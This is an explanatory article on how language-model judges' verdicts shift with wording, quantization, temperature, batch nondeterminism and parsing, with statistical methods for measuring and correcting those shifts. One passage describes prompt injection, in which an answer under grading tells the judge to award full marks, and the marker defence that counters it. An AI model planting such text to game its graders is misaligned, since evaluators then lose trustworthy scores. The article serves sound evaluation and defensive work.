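# How Model Configuration, Prompts and Adversarial Inputs Change the Verdicts of Language-Model Judges

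## What a language-model judge is and how its stability is measured

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores, compares or labels the output of another model. Many evaluators call it an "autograder". Suppose a company wants to know how well its chatbot explains inflation. There is no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so the company can instead send each explanation to a second model with an instruction to grade it. The label, score or choice that the second model returns is the judge's verdict.

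A language-model judge's verdict can change even when the substance of the answer it is judging stays the same. This can happen when someone rewords the instruction, stores the judge's weights at lower numerical precision, replaces the software around the judge, or hides a misleading sentence in the answer. Measuring these changes requires specifying the judge's inputs and outputs and defining what counts as a difference between verdicts.

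### Origins, formats and uses

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. At the time, most benchmarks consisted of questions with short answers that a program could check. They could barely distinguish chat models from the base models they were built on, although users strongly preferred the chat models. Zheng and colleagues built two tests based on human preference instead. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, each with a follow-up. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

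They then compared human votes with verdicts from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On the first turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Both figures exclude ties, and the first also excludes every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. These exclusions removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the experts. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. GPT-4 could thus stand in for an expert about as well as another expert could, though that is a modest standard on close comparisons.

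The case for judges rests on this broad agreement, together with cost and scale. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe simple judges with a written grading scheme as orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert human graders. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, also cites consistency in its official guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), because evaluators can apply one grading procedure to many models. The guidance also tells them to check a judge against human judgments on a representative sample. However, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) identifies four common assumptions behind the use of judges and describes problems with each.

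In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives one answer and returns a label or a score, often from 1 to 10. Either format can be reference-guided, meaning the prompt also contains a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues introduced reference-guided judging because GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics problem that it could solve when asked separately.

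The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging depends partly on the number of chatbots. Ten chatbots make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, while pointwise judging needs only one call per answer. But pointwise judging can miss small differences between two good answers, and its scores may drift if someone replaces the judge. As a compromise, some leaderboards compare every chatbot with one fixed opponent.

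The most visible use of a judge is scoring benchmarks, but judges also choose among candidate answers before a user sees any of them. Developers often use a reward model for this, which is a model trained to output a single score for an answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model scores each answer independently and the higher score wins, whereas a pairwise judge receives both answers together. Verdicts can also be used to train a model to produce the kind of answer the judge favours, a use that *FairJudge* (2026) lists alongside evaluation.

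Safety researchers also use judges to measure how often jailbreaks succeed. A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce content it was trained not to produce for safety reasons. A safety judge labels each response as harmful, harmless or a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

Unstable verdicts matter more in some of these jobs than in others. A few changed verdicts can leave a benchmark average the same if they cancel out. When a judge picks the one answer that a user will receive, a single changed verdict means the user gets a different answer.

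### From answer to score

The software that runs a judge, called the harness, builds the judge's prompt, calls the model, reads the reply and computes the score. *Model Grading*, the documentation for the judging tools in the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect harness, describes each step. For example, a chatbot might be asked "What is the capital of France?" and answer "Paris, on the Seine."

The harness first fills in a template with the question, the answer, a criterion (the answer should name Paris) and instructions to reason first and then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. Because the chatbot under test wrote the answer, the prompt is open to prompt injection, which is text inside the judged material that is meant to work as an instruction to the judge. For example, the answer might also say that the grader should award full marks. Inspect's default template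 therefore places each field between markers that carry a random code. The harness generates the code after the chatbot has answered, so a forged marker in the answer cannot contain it.

The harness then calls the judge. The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Inspect leaves it at the provider's default, often 1.0, so grades for borderline answers can change from run to run. A temperature of zero reduces this variation but may not eliminate it. Grades can also depend on which copy of the model the provider runs. Some providers use quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example) to save memory and money, and slightly alters the model's calculations. Guardrails, which are safety training or separate filters that make a model refuse or block its output, can also leave the harness with a refusal instead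 of a grade.

The judge's reply is ordinary text, so a parser has to find the verdict in it. Inspect's parser takes the last grade in the reply, because an earlier one might be quoted from the answer being graded. If the parser finds no grade, a fallback rule determines what the harness records. Inspect, for example, leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the average.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran a debate experiment in which the harness recorded a win for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. If a tenth of replies were unreadable, this rule would give A a tenth of all verdicts without any judging. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, prevented most parsing failures with structured output, a setting that restricts the reply's verdict field to A, B or "tie".

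Aggregation turns the separate verdicts into a score. For one judge, the score is usually an average, either the share of answers judged correct or the share of comparisons won, with a tie counted as half a win. For a panel of judges, Inspect requires a verdict to have a majority of the whole panel, so if one of three replies is unreadable, the other two must agree or the item stays unscored.

*Jagged Judges* (2026) observes that most judges in use probably return one verdict and never receive a counterargument. But some pipelines add an argument stage before the verdict, in which models argue opposing sides or criticise an answer. The judge then receives their arguments along with the answer, so more parts of the pipeline can change.

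### Stability, bias and validity

A judge is stable if it returns the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. The strictest check is to send the identical prompt twice, and the share of verdicts that match is called the repeat agreement. Looser checks change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the instruction or the precision of the weights.

Bias is a systematic lean, such as position bias, which is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Evaluators measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If a judge sees ten pairs, picks the same answer both times in seven of them, and picks whichever answer comes first in the other three, the first slot wins 13 of 20 verdicts, or 65%. That is 15 percentage points above an even split. If another judge picks the same answer both times in six pairs, the first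 slot both times in two, and the second slot both times in two, the first slot wins half the verdicts. This second judge has no overall lean, but it is less stable under reordering because its choice changes on four pairs instead of three.

Validity concerns whether the verdict is right. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which borrows from measurement theory in the social sciences, calls a judge's scores valid when they can be meaningfully interpreted as measures of the concept they are supposed to assess. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns this into two conditions. The verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it must change after a small edit that does. A judge that passes every answer meets the first condition but fails the second.

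Stability cannot establish that a judge is valid. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always prefers the first answer. This judge has perfect repeat agreement but the largest possible position bias. Instability does count against validity, because two opposite verdicts on the same prompt cannot both be right. When two answers are equally good, though, there may be no right choice, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

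### Measuring a change in verdicts

The table below gives an invented example in which a human expert has labelled ten answers "pass" or "fail". Two versions of one judge, such as the original and a quantized copy, then label the same answers.

| Item | Human label | Version 1 | Version 2 | Verdict changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | no |
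| 4 | pass | pass | pass | no |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | yes |
| 6 | pass | fail | pass | yes |
| 7 | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| 8 | fail | fail | pass | yes |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | no |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | no |

Each version matches the human label on eight items, so both are 80% accurate, but they disagree with each other on four answers. Version 1 passes 40% of the answers and version 2 passes 80%, so switching from version 1 to version 2 would double a chatbot's score without changing the judge's accuracy.

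The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ between two conditions, here 4/10 or 40%. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on low-precision computation in language models, gives the formula relating flips to accuracy. A flip from wrong to right is a help, and a flip from right to wrong is a hurt. The change in accuracy is helps minus hurts, divided by the number of items, here (2 − 2)/10 = 0. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when many verdicts flip. With three or more possible verdicts, a flip can also lead from one wrong verdict to another, which does not affect accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that helps and hurts roughly cancel in quantized language models, and *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports the same for judges and reward models.

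Ayyagari defines a judge's flip rate on an item as the share of pairs of repeated runs in which the verdicts differ. Ten runs make 45 pairs. If the judge picks A eight times and B twice, the verdicts differ in 8 × 2 = 16 of those pairs, a flip rate of 36%. A change from B to a tie counts as a full flip. The judge's overall rate is the average over all items with at least two readable verdicts. Some studies instead report the share of runs that match the majority verdict, which would be 80% for the same ten runs. Figures for "consistency" are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

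Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance using the formula κ = (p − e)/(1 − e), where p is the observed agreement between two raters and e is the agreement expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Version 1 passes 40% of answers and the human passes 60%, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.48)/(1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. The correction matters most when one label dominates. If the human passes 90% of answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with the human 90% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

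False-positive and false-negative rates show which way a judge errs. With "pass" as the positive label, the false-positive rate is the share of truly failing answers that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of truly passing answers that it fails. Version 1 has a false-positive rate of 0/4 and a false-negative rate of 2/6, or 33%. Version 2 has a false-positive rate of 2/4, or 50%, and a false-negative rate of 0/6. Their equal accuracies don't show that version 1 is too strict and version 2 too lenient. For safety judges, the positive label is normally "harmful", so a false negative is a harmful response that the judge labels safe.

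McNemar's test checks whether a difference in accuracy between two judges on the same items could easily be due to chance. It uses only the items that exactly one judge gets right, and measures how evenly they split between the two judges. In the table, each version is right on two items that the other gets wrong. The split is even, so the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither version were better, is 1. A nine-to-one split would give a p-value of 2 × (1 + 10)/1,024, or about 0.02.

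A high p-value here means only that accuracy shows no clear change; the flip rate can still be large. The same test can also compare the verdicts. All four flips in the table go from "fail" to "pass", which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This may reflect greater leniency, but four flips are too few to establish it. Unreadable replies complicate both uses of the test because a difference in parsing can be mistaken for a difference in judgment. Yang and colleagues therefore apply it only to items on which both judges returned a readable verdict.

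## Mathematical models of when a verdict changes

Simple probability models can estimate two things that a flip rate doesn't show, provided their assumptions hold: which verdicts are likely to change, and how far the changes will move a final score.

### Noise on the margin

A judge's margin, m, is how strongly it prefers one answer to another. For a reward model, the margin is the difference between the two answers' scores. For a pairwise judge that writes its verdict, *The Vulnerability Window* uses the difference between the logits for "A" and "B", averaged over both orders of the answers. Logits are the raw numbers the model computes for each word before choosing one.

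The paper treats quantization as a random disturbance, ε, added to the margin. The verdict flips when m + ε has the opposite sign from m. Assume that ε follows a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, whatever the size of m. If m is positive, a flip requires ε to fall below −m, which has probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Negative margins mirror this, so the general formula is:

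P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

If σ is 0.4 points on a reward model's scale, two answers scored 0.2 points apart have |m|/σ = 0.5, and the verdict flips with probability 31%. The probability falls to 16% when the scores are 0.4 points apart and to 2% when they are 0.8 points apart.

The overall flip rate is the average of these probabilities, so it depends on how many comparisons have small margins. If 10 of 100 comparisons have a margin of half σ, 20 have a margin of σ and 70 have a margin of 2σ, the expected number of flips is 3.1 + 3.2 + 1.6, or about 8. Halving the noise or doubling every margin cuts this to about 2.

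An evaluator can estimate σ without data on flips by running both versions of the judge on the same pairs and taking the standard deviation of the change in margin. *The Vulnerability Window* estimates σ on half of its pairs and predicts flips on the other half.

Each assumption can fail. If quantisation favours whichever answer comes first, the disturbance no longer has mean zero, and close calls flip mostly in one direction. If it shrinks large margins more than small ones, ε depends on m. Large disturbances may also be more common than a normal distribution predicts. In the paper's tests, the formula predicted too many flips for reward models and, in some cases, too few for judges that write their verdicts.

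### Wording against the judge's own noise

A reworded instruction may push many verdicts the same way. Evaluators often can't see a judge's logits, but they can still measure the effect of wording from verdicts alone. A judge may also change its verdict when it receives the identical prompt again, so in *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) send each item to the judge four times, twice with each of two wordings. They subtract the agreement between repeats of the same wording from the agreement across wordings.

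For one item, let p<sub>k</sub> be the probability that the judge returns verdict k under wording A, and q<sub>k</sub> the probability under wording B. If calls are independent, two calls with wording A agree with probability Σp², two calls with wording B agree with probability Σq², and one call with each wording agrees with probability Σpq. The expected gap is then:

Σpq − ½(Σp² + Σq²) = −½Σ(p − q)²

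Suppose the judge passes an answer 90% of the time under wording A and 70% under wording B, so p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.7, 0.3). Agreement across wordings is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. Repeat agreement is 0.82 for A and 0.58 for B, an average of 0.70. The gap is −0.04, which matches −½(0.04 + 0.04). The formula needs repeats of both wordings, because repeating only A would give a gap of −0.16, and repeating only B would give +0.08, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the judge more consistent.

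The expected gap is negative whenever the two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities. With enough data, a test against zero will almost always detect some effect, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also test against a minimum effect of 0.02. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

A noisy judge can look insensitive to wording because noise makes p and q more similar. Suppose a judge favours "pass" under wording A and "fail" under wording B. With no randomness, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), and the gap is −1. If randomness changes these to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the gap is only −0.04, although the preference still reverses. When there are two possible verdicts and average repeat agreement is R, the size of the gap cannot exceed 2R − 1. Here R is 0.52, so the limit is 0.04.

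Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a gap when repeat agreement is below 0.90. They chose this cutoff after a pilot in which a misconfigured setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The cutoff is not neutral, because repeat agreement is part of the gap. They report their results with and without it.

### Separating wording, position and chance

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many wordings and both orders of the answers. It starts from two judges that each choose answer A half the time. One chooses at random under every wording, while the other always chooses A under half the wordings and always chooses B under the rest. Their average verdicts are identical, but only the second judge's verdict probabilities vary across wordings. Feng and colleagues call the pattern of variation in a judge's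 verdict probabilities the second-order response law.

Their measure of total disagreement is the probability that two calls, each with a randomly chosen wording and order, return different verdicts. It splits exactly into four parts: wording, order, their interaction, and chance variation between identical calls. In the 90% and 70% example, with order ignored, total disagreement is 0.32, of which wording contributes 0.02 and chance 0.30.

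Estimates of the wording part from a few calls are too high on average, because verdict counts differ by chance even between wordings with identical probabilities. With K wordings, two orders and R calls for each combination, the average excess is (K − 1)U/(2KR), where U is the chance part. Feng and colleagues remove this excess by using agreement between distinct calls. As a check, they labelled byte-identical prompts as different wordings, so the true effect was zero. With two calls per combination, the estimate for Qwen was 0.041 before correction and −0.005 after.

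The correction can change which judge looks more sensitive. On a shared set of 50 items, the uncorrected wording estimates were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. The corrected estimates were 0.005 and 0.018, reversing the order. The reversal is clear for those 50 items but less certain for new ones, because the interval that allows for a different choice of items just includes zero.

The correction also changes the apparent effect of lowering the temperature. For Qwen3.6-27B, going from temperature 1 to 0 cut the chance part from 0.354 to 0.006, while the corrected wording part rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate of the wording part was 0.055 at both temperatures. With 48 wordings and four calls, chance inflates that estimate at temperature 1 by 47/384 × 0.354, or 0.043, which is most of the 0.055. Wording sensitivity also increased in tests on 320 new items and with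 24 new wordings. Gemma 4 showed a smaller increase.

Lowering the temperature can make a judge more consistent when the same prompt is repeated but less consistent across different wordings. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are +1 under one wording and −1 under another. At temperature 1, the judge chooses A 73% of the time under the first wording and 27% under the second. At temperature 0.2, the log-odds are five times as large, and the judge chooses A 99.3% and 0.7% of the time, respectively. Agreement between repeated runs of the same wording rises from 61% to 99%, while agreement between the two wordings falls from 39% to 1%. This happens because the lower temperature removes most of the chance variation that partly hid the opposing preferences. If both wordings favoured the same answer, lowering the temperature would increase agreement between them.

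Greater repeatability doesn't necessarily make a vote more accurate. Feng and colleagues consider four votes, two in each order of the answers, from a judge that chooses the right answer 60% of the time on average. If order has no effect, the right answer wins a majority 47.5% of the time and the vote ties 34.6% of the time. If the judge instead always chooses the right answer in one order but only 20% of the time in the other, the average is still 60%, but the right answer wins a majority only 36% of the time and the vote ties 64% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls if ties count as abstentions, but rises from 64.8% to 68% if a coin toss settles them.

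Real votes showed the same dependence on the tie rule. Lowering Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of two-two ties from 19% to 39%. The estimated effect on accuracy was −1.9 percentage points when ties led to abstention and +8.0 when a coin toss broke them. The two effects clearly differed from each other, although neither was clearly different from zero.

### Separating prompt effects from answer quality

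These agreement measures treat a change from 4 to 5 on a rating scale like a change from 1 to 5. For ordered scores, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model. Educational testers use this kind of model to separate a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues use it to separate an answer's quality from the properties of the judge's prompt:

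P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b<sub>k</sub>)))

Here θ is the answer's underlying quality, which stays the same across prompts. Each prompt has its own thresholds, b<sub>k</sub>, and its own discrimination, a, which is how sharply its scores separate better answers from worse ones. Suppose θ = 1, a = 2 and the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5. The answer scores at least 4 with probability 73%. If a paraphrase raises the threshold to 1, the judge becomes stricter and the probability falls to 50%. If the paraphrase instead leaves the threshold at 0.5 but lowers discrimination to 1, the probability falls to 62% and the scores separate good answers from bad ones less sharply.

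Choi and colleagues fit the model to scores from an original prompt and three variants, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They then compute two diagnostics:

- **Prompt consistency** starts with how much estimated quality varies among answers that received the same score. It is the standard deviation of this spread across the four prompts, divided by its mean. Values below 0.1 are acceptable.
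- **Marginal reliability** is the variance in estimated quality between answers, as a share of that variance plus the uncertainty of the estimates. Values above 0.7 are acceptable.

If a judge has acceptable reliability but poor prompt consistency, this suggests a problem with the prompt's wording. Low reliability suggests a more basic weakness in the judge, even if its ratings agree across prompts. When GPT-4o rated summaries for relevance, it passed both checks, with values of 0.05 for prompt consistency (lower is better) and 0.92 for reliability. For coherence the values were 0.29 and 0.94, so the judge was reliable but sensitive to the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 rated factual consistency, its ratings were consistent across prompts (0.07) but had low reliability (0.55).

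All seven judges had reliability below 0.7 when they rated whether chat replies were understandable. The replies may explain this as much as the judges do, because if nearly every reply is understandable, judges have little difference in quality to detect. High reliability also doesn't show that a judge measures quality correctly, because the model estimates quality from the judge's own scores. If a judge rewards length under all four prompts, longer replies will get higher quality estimates. Choi and colleagues compare a judge with human raters in a separate step, after it passes both checks.

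### Panels with correlated errors

Majority voting is a common way to reduce the effect of unstable verdicts. If three votes are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. But judges often make mistakes on the same items. Yang and colleagues account for this with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability that a vote will be correct, near 1 for easy items and near 0 for items that mislead the judge.

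Let p be the average accuracy of one vote and ρ the correlation between errors. The item probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The probability that exactly k of K votes are correct is:

P(k) = C(K, k) × B(α + k, β + K − k) / B(α, β)

C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes from K, and B is the beta function. The panel's accuracy is the sum of P(k) over every k larger than K/2.

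For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, α is 0.3 and β is 0.129. Three votes then give these probabilities:

| Correct votes | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 8.8% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Majority correct | 78.4% | 70.4% |

The panel gains less than half a percentage point over a single vote, and even an unlimited number of votes would reach only about 70.8% accuracy. Correlated errors make unanimous verdicts more than twice as common but less reliable. A unanimous panel is right 74% of the time, compared with 93% when errors are independent.

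The formula assumes that all votes are equally accurate and that every pair of votes is equally correlated. This assumption suits repeated samples from one judge, for which Yang and colleagues found that the formula predicted panel accuracy much better than assuming independent votes did. A panel of different models would need a formula that allows unequal accuracies.

### From judge errors to a reported score

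Changes in a judge can also move a benchmark score while the tested model stays the same. Suppose a safety judge labels responses to jailbreak attempts, and r is the true share of harmful responses. TPR is the judge's true-positive rate, the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and FPR is its false-positive rate. The reported attack success rate is:

observed rate = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

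If 20% of a tested model's responses are harmful (r = 20%), a judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% flags 18% + 4% = 22% of them as harmful. If a new instruction raises the judge's FPR to 15%, it flags 30% of the same responses. A more lenient judge, with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, flags 16%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate, r. The observed rate is too high when r is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and too low when r is above it. For the original judge in the example, the crossover is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. This judge would therefore make a safe model look less safe than it is and a very unsafe model look safer, which shrinks the apparent difference between them.

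If the error rates are known, rearranging the equation recovers the true rate:

r = (observed rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.20. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes as the classic way to estimate prevalence from imperfect measurements. The denominator, TPR − FPR, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose labels carry no information.

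In practice, evaluators estimate TPR and FPR from responses that humans have also labelled. Any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1/J. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a judge with J of about 0.44, which makes such errors 2.3 times as large.

The number of human labels can limit precision more than the number of judged responses does. Suppose the judge labels 1,000 responses, and humans have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses to estimate its error rates. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 20% a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Judging an unlimited number of responses would reduce this only to about 4 points, because the error rates would still be uncertain.

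### When the error rates come from other data

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's true and false positive rates to be the same on the labelled sample and the test set, which is doubtful if the labelled responses come from a different model. The proportion of harmful responses can differ between the two sets. Lee and colleagues prove this, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* found an average bias below 0.7 percentage points when it varied that proportion.

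Suppose two chatbots each have a true rate of 20%, and the judge's FPR is 5% on the first and 15% on the second, perhaps because the second discusses dangerous topics in more detail when it refuses. The raw rates are 22% and 30%. If the evaluator corrects both with error rates measured on the first chatbot, the rates become 20% and 29.4%, which widens the false difference from 8 points to 9.4.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more severe case on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers (J of 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's). Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened the deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). With a different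 judge, the corrected deficit was 22 points.

Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but widened the interval, which then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each tested model and checking whether the values differ, but this check can miss problems. On mathematics questions, the two J values were statistically compatible and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

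PPI++ starts from the average of human labels on the tested model's own responses and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is uninformative. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues show that the original form of the method becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different success rate from the test, a difference that Rogan–Gladen can handle.

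*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained maximum likelihood for cases where human labels are scarce. The method finds the values of the failure rate (r), the share of failures the judge catches (TPR) and the share of acceptable responses it wrongly labels as failures (FPR) that make all the observed labels most probable. For example, a response that both the human and the judge label a failure contributes the probability r × TPR. A response that the judge labels a failure and no human has labelled contributes TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r). TPR and FPR must stay within ranges estimated from the human labels. If the judge caught 17 of 20 known failures, the range for TPR would be about 0.72 to 0.91.

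The ranges reduce random error but can introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the evaluator fixes TPR and FPR at slightly wrong values. Collecting more data does not remove the resulting bias, so with enough data an unconstrained search does better. When failures are rare, errors in FPR matter most. At a failure rate of 5%, a small error in FPR causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in TPR.

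On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives. Allowing the error rates to vary with the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30%, and the gains were largest when there were the fewest human labels. However, the allowed ranges for the error rates come from the labelled sample, so labels from a different chatbot could restrict the search to the wrong rates.

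## Experiments that repeat or reword the same judging task

The simplest experiments on judges repeat one task many times. Their results also provide a baseline for experiments on wording.

### The same task, fifty times

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on answers to 29 tasks in ten categories, including coding, ethics and roleplay. Each task had one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by the larger GPT-4o. At temperature 1, each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer on its own 50 times. Both models' answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the pairs were closely matched. Judges would probably be more consistent on pairs with an obvious winner.

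On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common one. Few tasks were near this average. The median was 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini. Fourteen tasks averaged 2.9% across the two judges, while the other fifteen averaged 23.6%. On one reasoning task, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict appeared in only 44% of runs, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. Coding, writing and reasoning tasks were the least stable, and knowledge questions were among the most stable.

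Yagubyan's average flip rate understates how often a verdict would change on a rerun, which Yagubyan puts at about one in seven. Unlike Ayyagari's flip rate, it counts departures from the majority verdict instead of disagreements between runs.

The order of the answers also varied across the 50 runs, because Yagubyan randomised it. A judge that always chose the first answer would split its votes about evenly between the two answers, even if its verdict never changed for a given order. The 13.6% therefore combines chance variation with position bias. In Yagubyan's separate test for position bias, answer A won the majority on 21 of GPT-4o-mini's 29 tasks. However, the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. Yagubyan acknowledges that the result could partly reflect the judge's preference for its own writing.

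Separate scores for the same answer also varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across repeats. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, so a single 9 against a single 8 is weak evidence that the first answer is better. Yagubyan attributes 45% of the variance in scores to noise within items, a share that would probably be lower if the answers varied more in quality.

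Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote made verdicts more consistent, with diminishing returns. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time. Matching it 90% of the time took about three runs, and 95% took 11. On the fifteen less stable tasks, even 90% took 15 runs. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, so if a judge usually prefers the worse answer, more votes will make it choose that answer more reliably.

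### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero should reduce flips, because the judge then always chooses the most probable next word. When Yagubyan did this, with ten runs per task, the average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to small variations in the provider's computation, but position bias could explain some of them if these runs also randomised the order of the answers.

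*Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) avoids this problem by studying a grader that returns "pass" or "fail". The grader is part of aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Aisev's code did not set a temperature, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. On some borderline items, the grader's verdicts split almost evenly over 20 identical runs. A safety evaluation that ran the grader once on such an item would have recorded one verdict, with no sign that the other was about as likely.

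Tamba then made 690 calls under seven conditions, covering two providers and five sampling configurations. Temperature zero reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. The verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when Tamba restricted the judge to the single most probable word at each step. Because these items were borderline, the result doesn't show how often the verdict on an ordinary item would flip. Temperature zero is also becoming less available, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting.

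The remaining variation comes from rounding. A language model computes its logits by adding long lists of numbers, and the computer keeps only a limited number of digits at each step, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

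According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines article by Horace He, the same prompt can produce slightly different logits at different times because a provider's server processes it in batches of different sizes. Each batch combines many customers' requests, and its size depends on how busy the server is. Nothing in the computation is random, and the routines that run the model normally add numbers in the same order when they receive exactly the same inputs. But they divide up the additions differently when the batch size changes. Engineers often attribute the variation instead to the order in which a graphics chip's parallel processors finish their work.

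He tested this by asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, which were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the next token, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When he substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Evaluators who run the judge on their own servers can accept the slowdown, but customers of a commercial provider usually can't choose the routines.

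Such tiny differences can change the verdict of a judge that replies with a single letter only when the logits for "A" and "B" are almost equal. A judge that writes out its reasoning first is more sensitive to them, because one changed word early on can alter all the reasoning that follows.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some safety judges changed their choice between two responses when the same comparison was repeated at temperature zero. It suggests that such a change can mean the judge treats the two responses as about equally safe, so it may not be a defect. The paper recommends averaging repeated runs, which shows when a comparison was close. A single verdict at temperature zero would hide this.

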